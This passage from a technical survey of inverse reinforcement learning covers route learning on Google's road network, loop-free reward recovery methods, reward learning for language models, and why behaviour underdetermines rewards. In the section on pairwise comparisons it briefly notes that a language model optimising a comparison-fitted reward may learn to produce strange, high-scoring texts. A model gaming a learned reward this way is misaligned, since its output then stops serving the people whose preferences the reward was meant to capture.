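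The same eigenvalue determines how long planning takes. Eventually, each pass of the recursion multiplies the remaining error by about $\lambda$. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 22 passes if $\lambda$ is 0.9 and about 230 if it is 0.99, so training slows well before it fails. For linear rewards, the weights that give a finite $Z$ form a convex set, so any weights on a straight line between two points in the set also give a finite $Z$. A gradient step that is too long can still leave the set. The researchers controlled this problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. RHIP with a finite horizon avoids it because it applies the recursion only $H$ times to values that start out finite.

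They also tried replacing the repeated passes with standard numerical solvers. The backward pass is a form of power iteration, a simple way to find a matrix's main eigenvector, and Arnoldi iteration is usually a better one. But the entries of this eigenvector shrink exponentially with distance from the destination, and at a distance of 50 units of cost an entry may be around $10^{-22}$. Arnoldi iteration was accurate for the large entries near the destination but not for the tiny ones, some of which came out negative. Such errors would be harmless in most applications, but a driver's choice probabilities depend on differences between the logarithms of these entries, and a negative number has no logarithm. Power iteration can work with the logarithms throughout.

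For the forward pass, they solved a system of linear equations directly, which was faster on networks of up to about 10,000 states but gave no benefit on larger ones. They also considered learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests. This would have been easy to scale, but they rejected it because the driver's actual route is often not among the suggestions.

### Later studies

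Barnes and colleagues described their work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, which is based on a literature search up to August 2026, lists no larger one, though it doesn't claim to be exhaustive. Later work on learning from drivers' routes has used much smaller networks. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) used 131,792 trips on a network in Seoul with 14,769 road links. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) learned road costs for Amap, a Chinese navigation service, by passing gradients through a shortest-path search, and tested the results on users at city scale.

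## Learning without repeated planning, 2021 to 2026

The Google study reduced the computation needed for planning, but its algorithm still had to plan again whenever the reward changed. Between 2021 and 2026, several groups tried to remove this inner loop or make each round of it easier. Some methods fit the action values first, then calculate the reward from them. The problem is most severe for language models, because no planner can go through every possible text.

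### Rewards from action values

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the reward that maximises the total along the demonstrations minus the soft value of the starting state. Computing that soft value is the planning problem. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid it with a change of variables. They search over $Q$ and recover the reward by rearranging the soft Bellman recursion:

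$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b \exp Q(s,b)$$

For the colleague going home, a left turn has a value of −6 and the High Street has a soft value of −4. The reward for the turn is the difference, −2, which reflects the two minutes it takes. Garg and colleagues prove that rewards and soft $Q$ functions correspond one to one, so a search over $Q$ covers every possible reward.

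The best policy for a given $Q$ is its softmax, which also needs no planning. Substituting the reward and the policy into the objective gives

$$\mathcal{J}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The function $\phi$ includes a penalty on the reward. One choice is $\phi(x) = x - \alpha x^2$, which keeps rewards small. The objective is concave in $Q$, so if $Q$ is stored as a table of action values, every local maximum is also a global maximum. This is not guaranteed if $Q$ is a neural network.

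The penalty matters more than it seems to. Take one path with certain outcomes and no discounting, and leave the penalty out. Since the value at the end is zero, the terms rearrange to

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, so the method has become behavioural cloning. Only the penalty depends on where each action leads, and it may not favour the true reward. The colleague's real rewards by the High Street are −2 for the turn and −4 for the drive home. Rewards of −0.14 and 0, the log-probabilities of her actions, predict the same turns. The squares of the real rewards add up to 20 and those of the log-probabilities to 0.02, so the penalty favours the log-probabilities, which don't include travel times.

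Random outcomes cause another problem, because the formula averages over next states but a recording contains only one per step. Kang shows that squaring a one-sample estimate adds its variance. With the level crossing on the colleague's way home, the left turn is worth −7, and the value after it is −4 on three evenings in four and −8 on the rest. Single trips therefore imply a reward of −3 or +1. These average to the correct value of −2, but their squares average 7 instead of 4, so a penalty computed from single trips is too high for an unpredictable road, as if its reward were larger in magnitude.

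Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn did 3 to 7 times better than earlier methods on Atari video games while taking a third as many steps in the environment. It also beat them when trained on a single demonstration with no access to the environment. They also found that its rewards correlated highly with the true ones. But when actions are continuous, the sum in $V$ becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so the method trains a separate policy network and again alternates between training two functions.

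Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, object to learning action values. Action values depend on the environment's transitions, so the learner has to learn the transitions and then subtract out their effect to recover the reward. It is also unclear whether the method would infer consistent rewards from experts who worked in different environments. A driver's $Q$ in one city is a poor guide to her $Q$ in another, even if she dislikes unlit roads in both.

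### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues keep the inner loop but shorten the learner's search. When the learner doesn't know the environment, it has to explore it in each round of reinforcement learning. Suppose it chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps, and the current reward function gives a reward only at the end of one exact sequence. A learner that always begins at the first step may have to try more than a trillion sequences.

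The demonstrations show which states lie along a good path. If the learner can start one step from the end of a demonstration, it has four actions to try. Once it knows the last action, it can start two steps from the end and try four more. It needs at most 80 trials in all. The algorithm based on this idea works backwards through the steps:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
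2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
3. Choose the policy for step $t$ that comes closest to the expert under whichever permitted reward separates the two most.
4. Move back to step $t-1$ and repeat.

Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems with $T$ steps and $|A|$ actions, ordinary IRL needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to find a policy that loses less than half the best possible reward. Each step of their algorithm needs a number of interactions that grows as $T^3|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so the total over all $T$ steps grows as $T^4$.

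The speed-up depends on a simulator that can start from any state in the demonstrations, and most physical robots can't be started that way. The proof also assumes that the true reward and the expert's policy are among those the algorithm considers. The exponential bound applies to specially constructed problems in an unknown environment, so it doesn't apply to a planner that has a road map.

Starting from the expert's states also hides some of the learner's own mistakes. If the average error per step is $\bar\varepsilon$, the total loss can reach $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, the same order as for behavioural cloning. The new algorithm can still do better than cloning, because it tries out what follows each action. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, an agent must stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learned policy moves down at the second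 of 20 steps with probability 0.1. Cloning copies the expert at the first step and loses 1.9 units of reward on average. The new algorithm learns to move up first, so that a later slip does no harm. For practical use, Swamy and colleagues propose mixing expert states with ordinary starting states, which they found faster than standard IRL on continuous control tasks.

### Classification and a few regressions

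A third way is to start with behavioural cloning and work out the reward afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with a method called GenPQR. The analyst has to supply some knowledge about the reward, in the form of a reference distribution $\mu$ over actions and their average reward $g(s)$ in each state. If $\mu$ always picks one action, this amounts to knowing the reward of that action, called the anchor. The method then has three steps:

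1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $u(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Find the action values of the fixed policy $\mu$ under the reward $u - g$. These satisfy
$$Q(s,a) = u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b)\Big]$$
A series of regressions can solve this equation, each using the previous estimate of $Q$ on the right-hand side.
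3. Compute the reward $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b) + g(s)$.

This works because $u$ is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. Potential shaping turns it into the other rewards that do, which have the form $u(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$. Requiring the average reward under $\mu$ to equal $g$ gives an equation for $c$. Its solution is minus the value of following $\mu$ under the reward $u - g$. Since $\mu$ is fixed, the equation is linear, with no maximum or log-sum, and the method solves it once.

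At the colleague's fork, suppose we know that the High Street is two minutes away and that the three roads lead home in 4, 5 and 6 minutes. With beta at 1, the logs of her turning probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Without discounting, step 2 gives action values of 5.86, 4.86 and 3.86. Step 3 subtracts 5.86 and adds the known −2, which gives rewards of −2, −3 and −4. The last two correspond to the unknown times to reach the ring road and the river road, 3 and 4 minutes. Setting all the known rewards to zero would have given 0, −2 and −4 with the same predicted turns, so the recovered rewards are only as accurate as the ones we supply.

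GenPQR also assumes that the expert follows the softmax model with a known discount and scale, and gives every action nonzero probability. Its error bound grows as the least likely action becomes rarer, because a small error in estimating a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. The method is therefore poorly suited to nearly deterministic experts, even though they are easy to imitate.

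The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR in a synthetic environment where the anchor action had zero reward. DeepPQR is an earlier method that learns a key quantity only from steps on which the expert took the anchor action. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the estimated reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70, respectively. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. A final test with 20 actions added 5,000 records of outcomes, without the actions that led to them, and used these to estimate the average reward. This cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

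These results support the second and third steps of the method, but they are weaker evidence that classification can replace the loop. In the direct comparison, both methods took their policy from AIRL, which alternates between reward and policy. Only the test with added outcomes used behavioural cloning throughout.

### Recovering values in sequence

Classification is awkward when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or the force of a robot's grip. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions in small steps. This teaches the policy the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more probable. Under the soft model with beta at 1, this direction is also the slope of the action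 value, since $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and $V$ doesn't depend on the action.

For example, suppose a driver's speeds on some road follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km/h and a standard deviation of 5. At 60 km/h the slope of the log-probability is −0.4, so each extra km/h lowers the action value by about 0.4. The slopes at all speeds determine $Q$ as $-(a-50)^2/50$ plus a constant. The constant says how good it is to be on this road at all, and the slopes contain no information about it. The method handles this in three stages:

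1. Train a network for $Q$ whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and require each expert action to beat nearby alternatives by a small margin. Then fit $V(s)$ by choosing the number $v$ that minimises the average of $e^{Q-v} - (Q-v) - 1$ over actions from a reference policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = \log \mathbb{E}[e^{Q}]$, the soft value.
2. Add an unknown constant $b(s)$ to the values of each state. Choose these constants to make the implied rewards small along recorded paths and the values zero in final states, then fit $V$ again.
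3. Compute $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for each recorded step, and train a reward network on the results.

The method runs each stage once and never updates a policy. It assumes that the expert follows the soft model and that the diffusion policy has learned the slopes exactly. It also needs recordings of the reference policy running in the environment. The second stage favors small rewards, as IQ-Learn does, whereas GenPQR requires outside knowledge. Leaving out the constants made the results worse on every task tested, but this doesn't show that real rewards are small.

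Chen and colleagues compared their method with eight others on three simulated mazes and three robot tasks. The table shows the correlation between each method's reward and the true reward, averaged over the six tasks, and the training time on two mazes. DRAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator.

| Method | Correlation | Rank correlation | Hours, small maze | Hours, large maze |
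|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential value recovery | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.80 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.76 | 13.33 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.88 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 3.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 10.88 |

The new method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. This gain is useful but far from exponential, and producing a policy still requires planning once with the finished reward. Chen and colleagues also found that performance fell when they used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the method learns slopes only near expert actions.

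IQ-Learn did poorly here on both measures, although its basic form needs no reward–policy loop. Its average correlation was the second lowest of the nine methods, whereas Garg and colleagues had reported high correlations. Competitors ran this comparison, and a different setup might favour IQ-Learn more. Still, the result shows that removing the reward–policy loop doesn't guarantee faster training or a better reward.

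### How many demonstrations a reward needs

Faster computation doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study this number for rewards that are linear in the features. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions over paths. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many demonstrations leave a quarter of that error instead of half. The squared error in the weights, measured by its effect on the predictions, shrinks at the same rate. They also prove that, when outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more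 than logarithmic factors.

In that case, classical large-sample theory gives an expected divergence of about $d/(2n)$. The Pittsburgh taxi study had 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, so the formula gives 0.006. If the model described drivers correctly, the shortage of data would have lowered the probability of a typical trip by only 0.6 per cent. Replacing the softmax over $Q^*$ with maximum entropy had nearly tripled that probability. Better features or a better likelihood could therefore help the 22-weight model a lot, even though more trips would have helped it very little.

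The theorem assumes that no combination of features is redundant, that the observer knows the transitions, and that someone solves the whole fitting problem, including the planning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments. When outcomes are random, they expect maximum likelihood to use the data more efficiently, but the likelihood can have several peaks, as in the example of the bus that doesn't come. They leave open whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

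Behavioural cloning achieves the same rate when the policy, rather than the reward, has a simple form with $d$ parameters. The choice between behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the policy or the reward is simpler to describe. The reward is simpler for drivers with many destinations, as on Google's road network.

### Texts as paths

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and everything written so far, and each token leads to exactly one new state. The 2008 path formula therefore applies without correction for random outcomes, but $Z$ is now a sum over every text the model could have written. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens.

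The two passes used for road networks don't help with text. Each state includes the whole text so far, so two different texts never reach the same state, and the number of states grows as fast as the number of texts.

IQ-Learn avoids this sum because its $V$ sums only over the possible next tokens, and a language model already computes a score for each. Without the penalty, its objective for a language model is the usual one, the log-probability of each next token in the demonstrations. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early attempt to apply IRL to language models and drew on IQ-Learn.

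Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, estimate $Z$ from samples, as guided cost learning did for robots. They want a process reward model, which scores every token of a solution and not just the final answer. They describe their method as the first to extend IRL to reasoning in language models, and say that earlier work on IRL for alignment treated a whole response as a single choice. For demonstrations, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. Training then repeats these steps:

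1. The model being trained writes four solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker marks them.
2. Correct solutions join Claude's as demonstrations. Each failed solution gets an importance weight, as the sampled paths do in guided cost learning.
3. An update raises the average reward per token of the demonstrations and lowers that of the failed solutions according to their weights.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the model. Its reward is the checker's mark plus a small share of the process reward, 0.05 or 0.1, with a bonus for entropy.

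The second step departs from maximum entropy because a sample containing only failures cannot be used to estimate a sum over all texts. As a result, the fitted reward partly learns to predict the checker's marks. Wu and colleagues introduced this sorting because training was unstable without it, and they report that it also improved the results considerably.

They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, on five sets of math problems and two sets of coding problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

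| Training method | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Imitating Claude's solutions | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| KTO, offline training without an explicit reward | 26.3 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| RL-Tango, step scores from a second language model | 30.2 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Step scores from repeated attempts to finish each solution | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
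| PRIME, token rewards learned from the checker's marks | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Checker's marks only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Imitation, then checker's marks | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. The most informative comparison is with imitation followed by the checker's marks, since that method also uses Claude's solutions, and rePIRL beats it by 4.5 to 7.8 points. Copying the solutions made both models worse than no training at all, so the learned reward made better use of the same demonstrations.

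rePIRL's lead over training on the checker's marks alone is less secure. For the smaller model in mathematics, the lead is 1.8 points (the paper's text gives 2.8, but its results table doesn't support that). Most of this lead comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. rePIRL solved three of them and the simpler method solved one. rePIRL's 4.3-point lead in coding with the larger model is more convincing. Training the smaller model on mathematics took 13.3 hours with rePIRL, compared with 9 hours with the simpler method.

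Wu and colleagues also froze the process reward and used it, without a checker, to train a fresh copy of the larger model on a different set of mathematics problems. The model performed comparably to one trained with the checker's marks. This is the better test of the reward itself. In guided cost learning, by contrast, the finished reward worked poorly for a new policy in the pouring task. But the frozen process reward had already learned from a checker on similar problems, so the result doesn't show that demonstrations alone would have been enough.

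### Choosing between two texts

Learning from pairwise comparisons avoids $Z$ altogether. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is a softmax with two options:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The path formula leads to the same expression. If texts $A$ and $B$ have probabilities $e^{R(A)}/Z$ and $e^{R(B)}/Z$, $Z$ cancels once we know that one of the two was chosen. With beta at 1, the colleague going home prefers the High Street to the ring road with probability 0.881, however many other routes the city has. In a demonstration she chooses among all the routes, so we need $Z$, the sum over all of them.

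Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same cancellation to train a language model without a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that best trades off reward against staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, that policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

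Here $Z(x)$ is again a sum over all possible answers. But both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards. The likelihood of the human judgement can then be computed from the model's probabilities alone. Wu and colleagues point out that the missing $Z$ matters again when recovering the reward from the trained model. The formula can be used to rank answers to the same prompt, but it can't be used to compare the rewards of good answers to different prompts.

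Someone has to make the comparisons, and the fitted reward describes that judge's preferences rather than the writer's. Each judgement gives at most one bit of information. Comparisons also don't lower the reward of texts that no one has compared. Maximum-entropy IRL does, because $Z$ sums over all texts, so raising the reward of a text outside the demonstrations raises $Z$ and makes the demonstrations less probable. A reward fitted only to comparisons can be high for strange texts unlike any the judge has read, and a language model trained to maximise that reward may learn to write them.

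## What behaviour reveals about the reward

A fitted reward can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without being the agent's own reward. The maximum-entropy principle selects one distribution over paths, but many reward functions produce it. Whether this matters depends on what the fitted reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can use any reward that helps it do so. Someone who wants to know what a person prefers needs a reward close to the person's own.

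An observer cannot work out the reward of an agent that follows the soft model of maximum causal entropy, even if she knows the agent's exact probability for each action in each state, the transition probabilities, the discount factor $\gamma$ and beta.

### Any value function will fit

Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked with dynamic discrete choice, the equivalent model from economics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it in the language of reinforcement learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Take the observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward function produces $\pi$ and has $v$ as its soft value:

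$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that each next state is worth $v(s')$. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of $v(s')$. The last term of the formula cancels, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$.
2. The soft value of the state is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a)) = v(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities add up to one, so this equals $v(s)$.
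3. The function $v$ therefore satisfies the soft Bellman recursion, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below one. So $v$ is the soft value, and the policy $\exp(\beta(Q - v))$ is $\pi$.
4. Conversely, any reward that produces $\pi$ has some soft value $V$. Rearranging the policy formula gives the equation above with $v = V$, so no other rewards fit.

The same formula holds without discounting for a trip that ends, such as the colleague's drive home. With beta at 1, all three of these reward functions send her left, right and straight on with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016:

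| Reward function | Turning left, right, straight on | Driving home by the High Street, ring road, river road |
|---|---|---|
| Minus one per minute | −2, −3, −4 | −4, −5, −6 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Odd tastes | −16, −3, −30 | +10, −5, +20 |

The last row describes a driver who hates turning onto the High Street and loves driving along it. Her route totals are −6, −8 and −10, the same as those of the driver who only wants to save time.

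Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, a term of the form $\Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential. The discounted potential subtracted at each step cancels with the one added at the next, so over a whole path only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping does not change the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) extended this to soft policies in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They describe shaping as sufficient and necessary for the policy to stay the same.

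If the reward can depend on the next state, two rewards can lead to the same choices even when no potential connects them, so the word "necessary" needs a qualification. The level crossing near the colleague's home delays her by four minutes on one evening in four. A penalty of 4 on those evenings has the same average as a penalty of 1 every evening, so both lead to the same choices. If the crossing starts closing on half of all evenings, the average penalties become 2 and 1, and the choices may differ.

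A perfectly rational agent reveals even less about its reward than a noisy one. Its choices show which action is best in each state, but not how much better that action is than the others. A reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else would explain all its choices.

### Counting the unknowns

An MDP with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 rewards to find. The observer knows the probability of each action in each state, but the four probabilities add up to one, so only three are independent. That gives her 300 equations for 400 unknowns, which leaves the 100 values $v(s)$, one for each state, free. Watching for longer makes her estimates of the probabilities more precise but adds no equations.

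One of the 100 is usually unimportant, but the others can matter. That one adds the same constant to every reward, which changes no decision in any environment if the task never ends.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the starting point of GenPQR, the method built on a classifier and regressions. This formula contains neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning. A learner can therefore solve the inverse problem and predict the agent's behaviour perfectly with a reward that gives no information about the agent's aims beyond its policy.

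The observer also has to be told beta, because she cannot separate it from the scale of the reward using her data. Suppose one driver turns left for home 87 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent. The second may care twice as much about each minute, or care equally and be twice as consistent. Seeing both drivers in more cities would not help, because every policy would depend only on the product of beta and the reward. To separate them, the observer needs to know the size of some difference in reward from another source.

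### Why three goals are easier to tell apart

Goal inference mostly avoids this ambiguity. If the colleague's reward is minus one per minute and only her destination is unknown, a few evenings are enough to tell whether she is going home or to the gym, because she turns left with probability 0.867 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. In the MDP with 100 states, the observer can use 300 independent probabilities to choose among three hypotheses. The observer can also estimate beta, because the reward already has a fixed unit.

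Two goals can still be indistinguishable if they give the same action probabilities in every state the observer sees. For example, if a gym shares a car park with a café, an observer who sees only the roads a driver takes can't tell which one she visits, however many trips they record. Goals in different places usually give different probabilities in at least one observed state.

The difference comes from restricting the rewards to a short list of goals, not from the likelihood. With unrestricted rewards, a softmax over $Q^*$ leaves the same number of unknowns free, since it too depends only on differences between action values within a state. If a Bayesian method gives every state and action its own reward, more data never narrows the posterior along the directions in which shaping changes the reward. A short list of goals excludes the shaped rewards in advance, but it also excludes the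 colleague's true reward if she enjoys the High Street for its own sake.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity is harmless for each of the standard models of behaviour if the observer uses the learned reward only in the environment where they learned it. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy for the learned reward is also best for the true one. They find no such guarantee for a new environment.

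Suppose the council builds a one-minute link from the start of the ring road to the start of the river road, and an engineer adds it to the map with a reward of −1. For a driver who wants to save time, turning right and taking the link takes 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 minutes, longer than any sensible route. Under the odd tastes in the table, the same trip earns −3 − 1 + 20 = +16, far more than the −6 for the High Street. A planner using that reward would send her on the 10-minute trip every evening, even though the reward perfectly predicted her behaviour before the link was built.

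Cao and his co-authors connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasting models. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may fail when used to choose a new policy.

In Google's road network, the ambiguity is large but mostly harmless. The richest reward there has a separate parameter for every connection. Adding 5 to every connection out of a state and subtracting 5 from every connection into it doesn't change the total reward of a route that passes through. Routes that start there all gain 5, and routes that end there all lose 5. Trip data can't determine these amounts, however many trips and destinations it covers, so they depend on the penalty on parameter size. This doesn't affect route planning, because a search compares only routes with the same start and end, but it is another reason not to interpret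 a single parameter as a driver's opinion of a road.

### Extra information that determines the reward

GenPQR needs an anchor, an action whose reward is known in every state, to supply the 100 equations the observer lacks. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough to determine every other reward. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst specifies. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a reward of this form exists for every policy. That is right for predictions in the same environment, but for predictions in a new one the assumed value has to be true.

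A second environment can also help. Suppose two agents share a reward and a beta but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. The reward formula must give the same answer for both, so

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = v_2(s) - v_1(s) + \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough, meaning that no reward function except a constant is pure shaping in both. Observing behaviour under two discount factors can be enough. In the extreme case, an agent with a discount factor of zero responds only to immediate rewards, so its choices show how those rewards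 differ between actions in each state. The choices of a more patient agent then show the value of future rewards.

The condition fails if actions have no effect on where the agent goes next. It also fails for trips to different destinations on the same roads, as the Google example shows. When two environments are nearly alike, the equations have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in that solution. Two people, or one person on two occasions, must also share exactly the same reward, which is a strong assumption.

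A deadline can provide the information about the reward that a second environment would, if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the final state's value. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and that known value. One step earlier, they also depend on the unknown rewards of one more step. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used this to recover rewards when outcomes are certain, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extended the argument to random outcomes. If outcomes are certain, the agent can stay where it starts, and it can reach every state within $d$ moves, a deadline of $d + 1$ steps is enough to recover the reward.

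The observer can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. She then has 100 unknown rewards and 300 equations, so most policies fit no such reward, which lets her test the assumption. Even when a reward does fit, it may not be unique. For example, suppose an agent on a chessboard must move one square at each step, always to a square of the other colour. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every white one changes none of its choices, because the addition at each black square cancels the discounted subtraction at the white square that follows it.

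Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one move from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. On the chessboard, black squares are linked only to black ones. If the agent may also stand still, the two colours become linked and the ambiguity disappears. In general, when outcomes are deterministic and rewards are discounted, the state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same holds for random outcomes if each state offers at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

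AIRL, the adversarial method that learns a reward separately from its shaping terms, relies on this result. Its conditions concern the reward, the outcomes and the connections between states. Kang adds that the data must cover the states and that training must reach its exact equilibrium. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also corrects the original statement of the connection condition, which left the role of actions unclear. If an agent has only one action, and that action can lead to any state, all the states are linked but the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

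In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) adopt a convention for choosing among the rewards that fit the policy: they take the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. If the fork were a single decision that the colleague repeated forever, the rewards for left, right and straight on would be +0.30, −1.70 and −3.70. These are the log-probabilities shifted so that their average under her policy is zero.

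The convention makes results reproducible, since two teams with the same data will try to estimate the same reward. It also gives them a specific reward to measure error against, and Belomestny and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the estimate of the policy improves. They say that the convention only picks one of the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, so the ambiguity remains.

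### Preferences or mistakes?

All these remedies assume that the agent follows the soft model. An observer who is unsure of that has to infer from the same behaviour both what the agent wants and how it turns wants into actions. One way to choose among the possible explanations is to prefer the shortest combined description of preferences and planning. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this criterion always admits degenerate solutions.

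It is easy to see what such solutions look like. Suppose the colleague usually turns left but sometimes misses the turning. Here are three ways to explain any record of her driving:

- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she did.
- She wants nothing, and her driving is pure habit.
- She is perfectly irrational, always does what she likes least, and hates everything she did.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The believable explanation, that she wants to get home quickly and is sometimes distracted, has to describe a preference and an imperfect planner separately and may well be longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the worst outcome adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so we cannot even use simplicity to determine whether she likes or dislikes driving time.

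The usual reply is that we infer preferences from behaviour together with an assumption that people are reasonably competent. A softmax with a positive beta builds in that assumption, which excludes the perfectly irrational driver. This is a good defence of the practice, but the assumption does not come from the behaviour, so the theorem's conclusion still holds. The assumption also does not settle which departures from competence are mistakes.

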